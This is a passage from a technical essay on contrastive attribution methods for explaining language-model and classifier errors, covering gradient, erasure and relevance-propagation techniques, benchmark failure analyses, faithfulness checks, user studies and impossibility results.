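$$\lVert\nabla_{x_i}(q_t-q_f)\rVert_1,\qquad \nabla_{x_i}(q_t-q_f)\cdot x_i,\qquad (q_t-q_f)(x)-(q_t-q_f)(x_{\neg i})$$

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the gap between the wrong and correct tokens' scores is to an input token, but not whether that token widens or narrows the gap. Gradient times input has a sign, which shows the direction. Erasure sets the input token's embedding to zero and measures how far the gap falls, which takes one extra run of the model per input token.

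### Grammar tests and a user study

To test the methods, Yin and Neubig needed cases in which they knew which word should matter. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". They scored each method by the reciprocal of the rank it gave to the decisive word, so a score of 1 means that the word always came first. Three of the GPT-2 results show when contrast helped:

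| Choice | Average distance to the decisive word | Gradient times input, ordinary | Gradient times input, contrastive | Erasure, ordinary | Erasure, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "themselves" or "herself" | 2.9 tokens | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| "this mouse" or "this mice" | 1.0 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| "this upset child" or "this upset children" | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

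Contrastive explanations did better overall, but much worse in the second row, where the decisive word comes directly before the noun. Ordinary gradient explanations tend to credit the word in that position anyway. When an adjective separated the two words, contrastive explanations did better again, and for most methods their advantage grew with the distance between the words.

Ten graduate students in machine learning tried to predict which of two words GPT-2 had preferred, giving 4,000 answers in all. The model had chosen the wrong word in half the cases.

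| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | When the model was right | When the model was wrong | Explanation judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient times input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

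Contrast raised the accuracy of the students' guesses by about 1.5 percentage points, a barely significant gain. They found contrastive erasure far more useful than ordinary erasure, but it hardly improved their guesses. When the model was wrong, they did little better than chance, whichever explanation they saw. The study is a good argument for naming a foil, but it gives little reason to expect that people given one will understand a model's mistakes.

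Yin and Neubig also grouped foils that had similar explanations. When the chosen word was "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "herself". When it was "page", one group consisted mostly of plural nouns, such as "tabs" and "icons". An analyst can use such groups to pick one foil for each kind of decision, such as gender or number, instead of going through thousands of tokens.

### How relevance propagation works

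Tan and colleagues applied token contrasts to failures on standard benchmarks. Their agent prompts averaged 12,374 tokens, so erasing one token at a time would take more than 12,000 runs per failure. They used layer-wise relevance propagation instead, which needs only one forward pass and one backward pass.

The method starts with the number to explain, here the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better one. It then works backward, and at each layer it divides every unit's share, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it. In a linear layer, each input gets a share in proportion to what it contributed:

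$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the value of input unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight in unit $j$ of the next layer, $z_j$ is the value of unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. (Software adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Take a network with two inputs, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, and two hidden units, $h_1 = 2a - b = 3$ and $h_2 = a + 2b = 4$. Let the logit gap be $2h_1 - h_2 = 2$.

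1. The gap of 2 consists of 6 from $h_1$ and −4 from $h_2$, so these are their relevances.
2. The value of $h_1$ consists of 4 from $a$ and −1 from $b$. Of its relevance of 6, $a$ gets $6 \times 4/3 = 8$ and $b$ gets $6 \times (-1/3) = -2$.
3. The value of $h_2$ consists of 2 from each input, so each gets half of −4, which is −2.
4. Adding up, $a$ has a relevance of 6 and $b$ has −4. The total is 2, the same as the gap.

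Multiplying out the formulas gives a gap of $3a - 4b$, so relevance propagation has assigned each input its weight times its value. This product is also the input's SHAP value against a reference of zeros. Relevance propagation therefore uses a reference too, although the user never chooses it.

Language models also contain nonlinear steps, and *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the rules for them. An activation function has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged. Normalization layers divide by a standard deviation, which the method treats as a constant.

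Attention is harder. It lets each position in the text collect information from other positions by multiplying that information (the values) by weights that set how much to take from each. An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and passes all the relevance to the values. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, so the explanation also covers why the model attended to a position. Tan and colleagues use AttnLRP.

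The softmax that produces the attention weights causes a further difficulty. Even if all its inputs are zero, a softmax over $N$ positions outputs $1/N$ for each. Achtibat and colleagues treat this as a hidden constant that absorbs some of the relevance, so the tokens' relevances, unlike SHAP values, need not add up to the logit gap.

The equal split is also somewhat arbitrary, because the resulting relevances can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. The relevances of the three numbers are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. The Shapley formula with a reference of zeros gives each number 8 in either case.

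Tests have given conflicting results about which variant is best. You et al. found that CP-LRP matched the effect of removing words from the input of BERT, an older language model, better than AttnLRP did. Arras et al. used the logit gap between singular and plural verbs and checked whether the subject was among the two most relevant tokens. For a small Llama 3 model, AttnLRP succeeded in 88% of cases and the older rules in 69%. For the smallest GPT-2, AttnLRP succeeded in 71% and the older rules in 74%, and a different method did better than both. Arras et al. couldn't explain the reversal. They also used only sentences in which the model had chosen the right verb, so their results are weak evidence of how accurate the methods are when a model chooses the wrong one.

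### Finding the wrong token and a better one

Tan and colleagues collected 926 failures from four benchmarks, most of them by the smallest model in the open Qwen3 family, which has 0.6 billion parameters. For each failure they looked for the error token, defined as the first token at which the answer leaves a correct path. Four stronger language models each proposed one, and people checked the cases in which at least two models agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked the same token in 56% to 74% of cases and came within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89%. Near agreement is of limited use, because moving the position by one token changes which choice the contrast explains.

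Next they looked for a replacement among the failing model's ten most likely tokens at that position and took the highest-ranked one that led back to a correct answer. If none did, they tried the top ten of a larger model from the same family, and if that failed too, they searched for one by hand. They kept a pair only if the replacement recovered the correct path and the logit gap was greater than 1. A gap of 1 makes the wrong token $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable as its replacement, while differences in numerical precision alone can shift a gap by about 0.5.

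| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Usable pairs | No suitable replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 20.8% | 67.3% |
| GAIA2 | Agent tasks | 300 | 17.0% | 68% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 19.6% | 36.8% |

Most of the remaining EvalPlus failures were excluded because nobody could identify an error token. The number of usable cases is uncertain. The rates imply about 145 for IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus together, but an appendix described as covering all of them gives 57.

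The analysis therefore leaves out about four fifths of the failures, and these are not a random sample. The recovery rule keeps failures that a single token could have prevented and removes those in which the model lacked the knowledge or skill to continue correctly from any token. The results apply to errors at an identifiable point, which may be a minority of failures in practice.

The rule could be looser if the explanation didn't depend much on the replacement. Tan and colleagues tried three other replacements for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten tokens that most favored the wrong choice were the same as before. This is encouraging but not surprising, because every gap includes the logit of the same wrong token. They don't report the overlap for tokens that favored the replacement, which matter more for their main finding that models give such tokens too little weight.

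### What the heat maps showed

For each usable pair, the researchers first removed special tokens, such as the marker at the start of the text, which often receive high relevance but carry no content. They then colored the prompt's remaining tokens by relevance, which was positive for tokens that favored the wrong choice and negative for those that favored the replacement. Two of the researchers judged whether the resulting map explained the failure.

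On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the map alone was enough in most cases. On all four benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens. In one IFEval case, the user asked for a Shakespearean-style travel itinerary for Japan without commas. The 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have followed the instruction. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but its relevance was not negative in this model, although it was in the 4-billion-parameter model.

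The other pattern, too much weight on irrelevant tokens, was especially common in code and agent tasks. In one EvalPlus case, the model had to list the even digits between two numbers, $a$ and $b$, given in either order. It started the range at $a$ rather than at the smaller number, and its map showed high relevance for the earlier "(a" in the function's first line. Many failures showed both patterns.

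These categories depend on personal judgment. Before discussing their criteria, the two annotators chose the same one of three pattern types in 39% of IFEval cases, 40% of MATH cases and 58% of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, they agreed in 83% of cases, but they measured this on only 24 cases, all from EvalPlus. The discussion probably made the definitions clearer, but it may also have led the annotators to make the same guesses.

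The label "underweighted" is hard to justify even when everyone agrees on it. In every failure in the sample, the wrong token has a higher logit than the right one, so support for the right one was by definition too weak. An annotator who knows the answer can nearly always find a word in the prompt that should have counted for more. To show that low relevance caused the failures, the researchers would have to choose the key words without seeing the maps, then compare the failures with similar prompts that the same model handled correctly.

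An appendix uses the comma case to argue that relevance propagation works better than plain gradients, because it gave more importance to "not allowed" and "commas". But if "commas" had a large positive relevance, the model didn't overlook the word, and reading it made a comma more likely. Repeating the instruction might then make the problem worse.

Masking gives more direct evidence that the highlighted tokens matter. On 60 failures, the researchers hid the tokens that ranked highest until the model no longer preferred the wrong token:

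| Method | Average tokens hidden | Failures in which the choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

A prompt writer could use such a ranking to decide which phrase to rewrite first. But the test counted any switch from the wrong token as a success, even if the new token was also wrong. It also had no random ranking for comparison, so we can't tell how many tokens it would take to change the model's choice if they were picked at random.

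Tan and colleagues turned off the model's written reasoning before it answers for all of these benchmarks except GAIA2. When they turned it back on for the IFEval cases, too little weight on relevant tokens was still the most common pattern, but its share fell from 70% of 20 cases to 58% of 19.

### Following relevance through the layers

The heat maps gave no clear explanation for 23 of the 57 cases in the appendix, so the researchers built attribution graphs for these. Each node is one token position at one layer, and each connection shows how much relevance passes from a position in one layer to a position in an earlier one. A heat map shows only the totals at the bottom of this graph.

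An ordinary backward pass gives the relevance of every node but not of the connections between them. To find the relevance of the connections, the method propagates one node's relevance back to the earlier layer, then repeats this for the other nodes. The software can process several nodes at once, and for a 252-token prompt, processing eight together cut the time from 1.26 seconds to 0.14. The researchers then removed the weakest connections, retaining 85% of the relevance between each pair of layers, and kept only the nodes that lead to the final prediction.

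In one case, the user asked the model to repeat a request word for word and then give two product names in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request correctly but then wrote "First" instead of the opening brackets. The logit gap was 5.25, which makes "First" about 190 times as probable as the brackets. The heat map showed strong relevance for both tokens. In the graph, the brackets took the lead at layer 16, where their relevance roughly doubled from 6.7 to 14.0, but large contributions to "First" at layers 18, 20 and 23 gave it the higher final logit.

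The graph shows where the model came to favor "First", but not why. The model had been copying from the prompt, and it probably continued into the sentence after the request, which begins with "First". Changing that sentence's opening word would test this explanation more directly than any graph.

Many of the MATH failures remained unexplained even with a graph. In one, the model correctly wrote that $1.0175^{20}$ is about 1.4 but then chose 0 as the next digit, when the answer is 1.41. No word in the prompt contains that digit, so a map of the prompt can't show the cause. The model calculated wrongly, and finding the error would probably require following individual units inside each layer. In another case, most of the relevance came from the marker at the start of the text and very little from the written reasoning, which suggests that the model had a built-in preference for the wrong token.

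Tan and colleagues also looked for regularities across the 23 graphs but found no clear types. They recommend aiming repairs at the last six to eight layers, because the largest changes in where relevance came from usually occurred between layers 20 and 26 of the model's 28. That pattern doesn't quite justify the recommendation, since the relevance of the final position grows from 0.66 at the bottom of the network to 18.85 at the top, and the largest changes would tend to occur near the top in any case.

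### Larger models and later checkpoints

If a larger model avoids a mistake, its map may show what the smaller one lacked. Tan and colleagues gave the token pairs from the 0.6-billion-parameter model's IFEval failures to models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Most of the gaps turned negative, meaning the larger models scored the replacement higher. The relevance of the instructions, which was not negative in the smallest model, also became clearly negative. Where the larger models still made the mistake, relevance hardly changed.

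They repeated the exercise on Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published versions from several stages of training. They started from its failures after 1,000 steps of training on example answers and found that the average gap shrank steadily with further training. Relevance changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000, mainly because the task description and the model's own earlier words favored the wrong token less. Later training on pairs of better and worse answers shifted relevance further toward the correct token, while the final stage of reinforcement learning changed it less.

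The researchers conclude that larger models make genuine improvements instead of exploiting accidental cues, but their evidence is weaker than it looks. They selected cases where the smallest model or the earliest version failed, so almost any other model would do better on those cases on average. Relevance propagation also distributes the gap itself, so when the gap turns negative, relevance will mostly turn negative too, and the total shift largely reflects the fact that the model now gives the right answer.

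If a larger model had learned to respect the instructions, as they conclude, relevance should change most in that part of the prompt. But relevance also became more negative in the task description and in the answer so far, and during Olmo's training it changed more sharply in those two parts than in the instructions. The maps are consistent with better attention to instructions, but they don't distinguish this from other explanations.

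### From tokens to phrases and steps

Many failures have no single wrong token. An agent may misread a date, choose a reasonable flight for the wrong date, and book it correctly. Tan and colleagues call contrasts between phrases or whole steps an important direction for future work.

For a model that writes from left to right, the natural score for a phrase is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses this sum to explain a span of several tokens. Subtracting the same sum for a second phrase gives a margin between the two:

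$$\sum_{k}\log P(y^{+}_k\mid x,\,y^{+}_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{k}\log P(y^{-}_k\mid x,\,y^{-}_{<k})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are the two phrases, and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens of a phrase before the $k$-th. Any words that the phrases share at the beginning cancel. At the first difference, the terms give the ordinary logit gap between two tokens. After that, each phrase has its own context, so even identical words can have different probabilities.

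Length also matters, because every extra token lowers the sum. Two extra tokens with a probability of 50% each lower it by $2\ln 2 \approx 1.4$, which is more than the gap that Tan and colleagues require. The fairest foil is therefore a phrase of the same length that differs in as few words as possible.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) uses such a foil with a model that fills in all the words of an answer over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. The model is given puzzles that list facts about which categories belong to which others, including some distractors, and ask which of two categories a subject falls under. The answer follows from a chain of two to five facts. Aswal and Hudelot compare the correct answer sentence with the same sentence containing the other category, and attribute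 the difference to the facts in the prompt.

In the 286 successes, support for the right answer was concentrated on the correct chain, well above chance. In the 69 failures, support for the wrong answer was concentrated on the facts that the model had cited in its reasoning. But where those facts differed from the correct chain, the correct chain supported the wrong answer about as much as they did. Because the researchers knew the relevant facts in advance, this is a fairer test of "underweighting" than an annotator's impression, and it doesn't suggest that the model simply neglected those facts. However, the model was small, the puzzles were artificial, and the comparison leaves out 145 of the 500 test cases because their answers fitted neither group.

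For an agent that works in many steps, the analyst must also decide whether the model's own earlier words can receive attribution. In Nguyen's 120 questions, those words received 29% of the attribution on average, and the question received 25%. When Nguyen held the words fixed and allowed only the prompt to receive attribution, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy" of concluding that the prompt didn't matter because most of the attribution fell on the model's own words.

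Suppose an agent books the wrong flight, and the attribution of the flight number points to a summary that the agent wrote ten steps earlier. To explain why the summary was wrong, the analyst has to find its first error, identify what the agent should have written there, and attribute the agent's choice of one over the other. If this traces the error to a tool result that the agent misread, the developer can change the result's format and rerun the agent from that point.

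Relevance propagation requires access to the model's weights and internal values. Tan and colleagues studied only open models with at most 8 billion parameters. The strongest models of 2026 are much larger and mostly closed, and their failures may be quite different. Developers who use a closed model can still apply Yin and Neubig's erasure method if the service returns log-probabilities for both tokens. They can delete one sentence or tool result at a time instead of one token, which keeps the number of runs manageable even for a long agent log.

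## Checking a contrastive explanation

A contrastive explanation can look convincing and still be wrong, whether its features are words in an agent's log or columns in a table. A developer can catch arithmetic mistakes with almost no effort, but checking whether the attribution values describe the model takes more work.

### Checks on the arithmetic

The first check is to add up the values. By the sum rule, the values for the 30-step run against all runs, (0, 1, 1), must add up to 2, the run's margin minus the base value. A wrong total usually means that the two classes had different backgrounds, that the software dropped small values for one class but not the other, or that the base value belongs to a different output.

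With integrated gradients, a wrong total can also mean that the software took too few steps along the path. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example of $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, explained at $x = 1$ against a baseline of 0. The output rises by 0.993, but the gradient at $x = 1$ is only 0.034, so using this gradient alone would miss nearly all of the change. A correct total proves little, because a method that guarantees the sum rule passes automatically. Relevance propagation can fail this check even when there is no mistake, because hidden constants absorb some of the relevance.

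The next check is to swap the fact and the foil while keeping the background fixed. Every value should keep its size and change its sign, because the new margin is the old one times −1. If that doesn't happen, the background probably changed along with the foil. For example, the developer might explain tool error over state loss with state-loss runs as the background, which gives (0, 2, 2), and then explain state loss over tool error with tool-error runs as the background. If the average tool-error run has the same features as this one, the second set of values is (0, 0, 0). Both sets are correct, but they compare this run with different backgrounds.

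Some scores can't pass this check. Yin and Neubig's gradient norm has no sign, so it is the same in both directions. The weighted contrast compares each class with a different mix of rival classes. For this run, it gives (0.09, 1, 0.95) for tool error and (0.01, −0.99, −1) for state loss.

The developer can then try another foil. Replacing state loss with success changes the values from (0, 1, 1) to (2, 1, 0), so run length goes from irrelevant to most important. If the values hardly change with any foil, the contrast adds nothing, and the developer may as well report the ordinary attribution. This isn't necessarily an error, because the foils' logits may barely depend on the input features. To rule out software that ignores the foil, the developer can test a foil that obviously shares features with the fact.

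### Checks on the model

A more demanding check is to change the features with the largest values and run the model again. The margin has to move, not just the class score:

| Change to the run | Tool-error logit | State-loss logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 steps instead of 30 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| No tool error | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Context overflow | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Shortening the run lowers the tool-error logit as much as removing the tool error does, but it doesn't change the margin. An overflow eliminates the margin without changing the tool-error logit. A developer who checked only the tool-error logit would therefore wrongly accept run length as part of the contrastive explanation and reject overflow.

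The test on 202 pairs of classes, the image-blurring tests and the masking of prompt tokens were versions of this check. The check needs a random ranking for comparison, because hiding almost anything can change a model's output, especially if the altered input looks like nothing in the training data. If changing one feature has no effect, it helps to change the top few together before rejecting the explanation, because in an "or" model either feature is enough by itself.

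A common score for this kind of test is infidelity, the average squared gap between the change that the attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\mathrm{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

where $I$ is a random change to the input and $f$ is, for a contrast, the margin. The formula treats $\phi$ as an effect per unit of each feature, but a SHAP value covers the feature's whole distance from its reference. In the linear example, dividing each value by that distance turns (0, 1, 1) into (0, 2, −2), which are the weights in the margin $2e - 2c$, and infidelity falls to zero. Without the division, even a perfect set of SHAP values gets a bad score.

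The opposite test keeps only the highlighted features. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, studied text classifiers in which one component selects some words and a second component classifies the text from those words alone. The first component may already have made the decision and passed it on through the pattern of its selection. When they trained another network on only the positions of the selected words, it scored 35% to 42% on a news dataset where guessing would score 25%. The second component could therefore have used the pattern, though this doesn't prove that it did. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to let the model classify the full text first, then select contrastive evidence and verify that the model reaches the same decision from it.

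The ranking should also stay the same with a new background sample. If it changes, the sample is too small or the top features are nearly tied, as Hwang and colleagues found with borrowers. The developer should then report amounts and ranges instead of ranks. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, noticed similar shifts with a small language model that classifies the sentiment of movie reviews, but gives no figures.

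Changing the background doesn't test what happens when the developer retrains the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can match each model's own attributions, stay the same across retrained models and order every pair of features. Two such features can swap places up to half the time. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a related negative result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes attributing to groups of features instead, which also makes sense for a developer who expects to retrain.

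The most convincing check is to plant a difference and see whether the method finds it. Sarpong and Commey describe a version for text classifiers, which inserts words that give away the label, confirms that the trained model relies on them, and checks whether the attribution ranks them near the top. For a contrast, the developer could plant two markers in the training logs, one in every failed run and another only in runs with a tool error. After confirming that the model uses both, the developer can explain the margin of tool error over state loss, where the second marker should get a large value and the shared marker almost none. If the shared marker ranks high, the explained output or the backgrounds are probably wrong. If the second marker gets a low value, the method has missed a known difference, so a low value for a real feature means little.

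Planting markers requires retraining the model, and an obvious marker is easier to find than a subtle one. A quicker test is to replace the model's weights with random numbers, which should change the attribution values a lot. Guided backpropagation, a method for drawing heat maps, failed this test. As Sarpong and Commey say, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

### Does naming a foil make a difference?

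A contrast can pass all these checks and still tell the reader nothing new. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared ordinary and contrastive explanations of text classifiers. They used two sentiment datasets, biographies from five medical occupations, and descriptions of animals from eight biological classes. For the occupations and animals, they trained three kinds of language model in three sizes each. Their explanation methods were relevance propagation, gradient times input and the gradient norm. The rank correlations between explanations with and without a foil were often high:

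| Dataset | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical occupations | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| Animals | 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.70 to 0.86 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

For sentiment, the correlation between the two kinds of explanation was above 0.99. This is expected with two classes, since training pushes one logit up as it pushes the other down. T5 generates its answer as a word from its whole vocabulary, so its logits may have more in common, and the contrast would then remove more. For RoBERTa, the two kinds of explanation were also more alike when its predictions were more certain.

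Eberle and colleagues then asked people to mark the words that justified the label in 100 biographies, with three people answering each question. People marked eight words on average when the question was "why a surgeon?" and four when it was "why a surgeon rather than a physician?", or the equivalent for other occupations. In one surgeon's biography, "medical degree" was marked for the first question but not the second. But the words chosen for the two questions overlapped about as much as the words that different people chose for the same question. The models' explanations matched the human choices about equally well with or without a foil, differing by at most 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

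They conclude that people don't necessarily explain things contrastively. I would read the result more narrowly, if only because the

 guidelines for the contrastive question told people to leave out words that fitted the foil, which by itself would shorten their selections. The classes were also few and fairly distinct. A dentist and a psychologist have little in common, and Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that hundreds of similar classes could give different results. Nor does agreement with people show that an explanation is true to the model. The models relied partly on gendered words, which people never marked, so an explanation that exposed this bias would lose points.

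User studies support contrastive explanations more when the foil is something the user had in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, asked 628 people to pick the best of seven sports or workouts for fictional characters. A model trained on other people's answers predicted the most likely wrong choice, which became the foil. The software weighted the features of the recommendation and the foil, subtracted one set of weighted features from the other, and used a language model to describe the differences in prose. This is effectively a linear margin attribution, although the paper doesn't call it that.

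People who had this help for 14 tasks then did better on their own than people who had seen ordinary explanations, and they were no less accurate during the tasks. A random foil worked less well, though the difference was only marginally significant. The study measured what people learned about choosing workouts, not how well they understood the AI.

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested explanations of a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone, both with explicit goals and plans. The 104 participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two, with no clear preference in the other two. They never rated the contrastive explanation as significantly better in quality. Their trust was about half a point higher on a five-point scale with the contrastive explanation, but the systems were trustworthy, so the study can't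 show whether contrast would also raise trust in a faulty one. Winikoff suspects that a poor foil affected the result in one scenario. The robot explained why it had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by tossing it, and so didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip.

Other recent results are also mixed. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn and Alikhani, 2025) compared six kinds of explanation and found that contrastive ones were not generally the easiest to understand or the most popular. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026), people supervising a ship's collision-avoidance system found contrastive explanations helpful but reported a higher workload. Together, these studies support choosing the foil carefully more than they support any particular way of computing the values.

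### Predicting the effect of a change

Many people use attributions to predict what a model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their main theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness**, which is their name for the sum rule.
- **Linearity.** If a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the value it would get as the model's only input.

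Integrated gradients and SHAP with independent drawing have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional drawing but don't prove it. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary around its current value, with some background cases outside the range the user is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models can combine any behavior inside that range with straight lines outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

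A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose that half of the background runs took 10 steps and half took 50, and that the developer wants to know how run length affects the margin between 20 and 40 steps. Two models give these margins of tool error over state loss, with straight lines between the points:

| Run length | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
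| Model B | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

For a 30-step run, both models have a margin of 0, and their margins average −1 over the background, so run length gets a value of +1 in both. Yet a slightly longer run raises the margin in model A and lowers it in model B. The attribution depends on the margins at 10 and 50 steps, which don't determine the slope at 30.

The general result concerns a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide which of two behaviors a model has:

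$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Specificity is the chance of recognizing the first behavior, and sensitivity is the chance of recognizing the second. Each is calculated for the model where it is lowest. A coin flip already reaches the limit, with a score of 0.5 on both.

Naming a foil doesn't avoid this problem, because a margin is another output, and the table above already shows margins. Looking at the two classes separately doesn't help either. If the state-loss logit is always 0, the tool-error logit equals the margin, and run length gets an attribution of +1 for tool error and 0 for state loss in both models. The proof constructs each output separately, so the same argument works for any number of classes.

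A theorem about the worst-case model might not matter much for ordinary models. In a linear model, for example, the attribution values reveal the direction of each effect to anyone who knows the background means. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks per dataset and 20 test cases. They moved each feature by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would increase the output and at identifying which features the model was sensitive to. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was near chance.

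These results undermine a common use of SHAP, but not its explanation of why a particular margin differs from the average. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results, a conclusion that needs a different test.

### Testing the change directly

Running the model twice more, at lengths of 20 and 40 steps, is enough to tell model A from model B. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs it takes to find out whether a model responds to a feature at all. They assume that the output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input. If the user tries $n$ random values within a distance $\delta$, a test with no false alarms detects a response of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

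$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

A specific question takes far fewer runs to answer than a general one. With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give a 92% chance. Searching for a joint effect of ten features takes about 20,000 runs for a chance of just over 90%, because the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

To test a contrast, a developer can change the input and record the margin between the two classes. For example, evaluating the model once on a changed input shows whether it would still favor tool error over state loss if the run had been 10 steps longer. The change should be realistic, so a developer who lengthens a run may also have to change features that depend on its length. Attributions can suggest which changes to try first.

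### What to report

A reader needs seven pieces of information to interpret a contrastive attribution. The table gives them for the 30-step run, next to the closest items in the ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey proposed in July 2026:

| Item | Example | Closest item in Sarpong and Commey's checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Margin of tool error over state loss | Model and scalar output |
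| Unit | Logit points | Model and scalar output |
| Foil | State loss, which the developer had expected | None |
| Background | All runs, with an average margin of 0 | Baseline or reference distribution |
| Absent features | Drawn independently | Value function |
| Estimator | Exact, using all eight coalitions | Coalition strategy and approximation budget |
| Variation | None from sampling; retraining not tested | Uncertainty and stability |

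The longer checklist also covers how the study defines and displays its features, which mathematical properties the method has, the results of sanity and faithfulness tests, and known failure modes. These are worth reporting for a contrast too, but a study can satisfy all ten items without naming a foil. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples, a report on an image classifier, gives the blur of the baseline, the number of integration steps and several test scores, but the output it explains is only the logit of the predicted class. A margin would fit under "scalar output", but the foil and the reason for choosing it deserve their own line.
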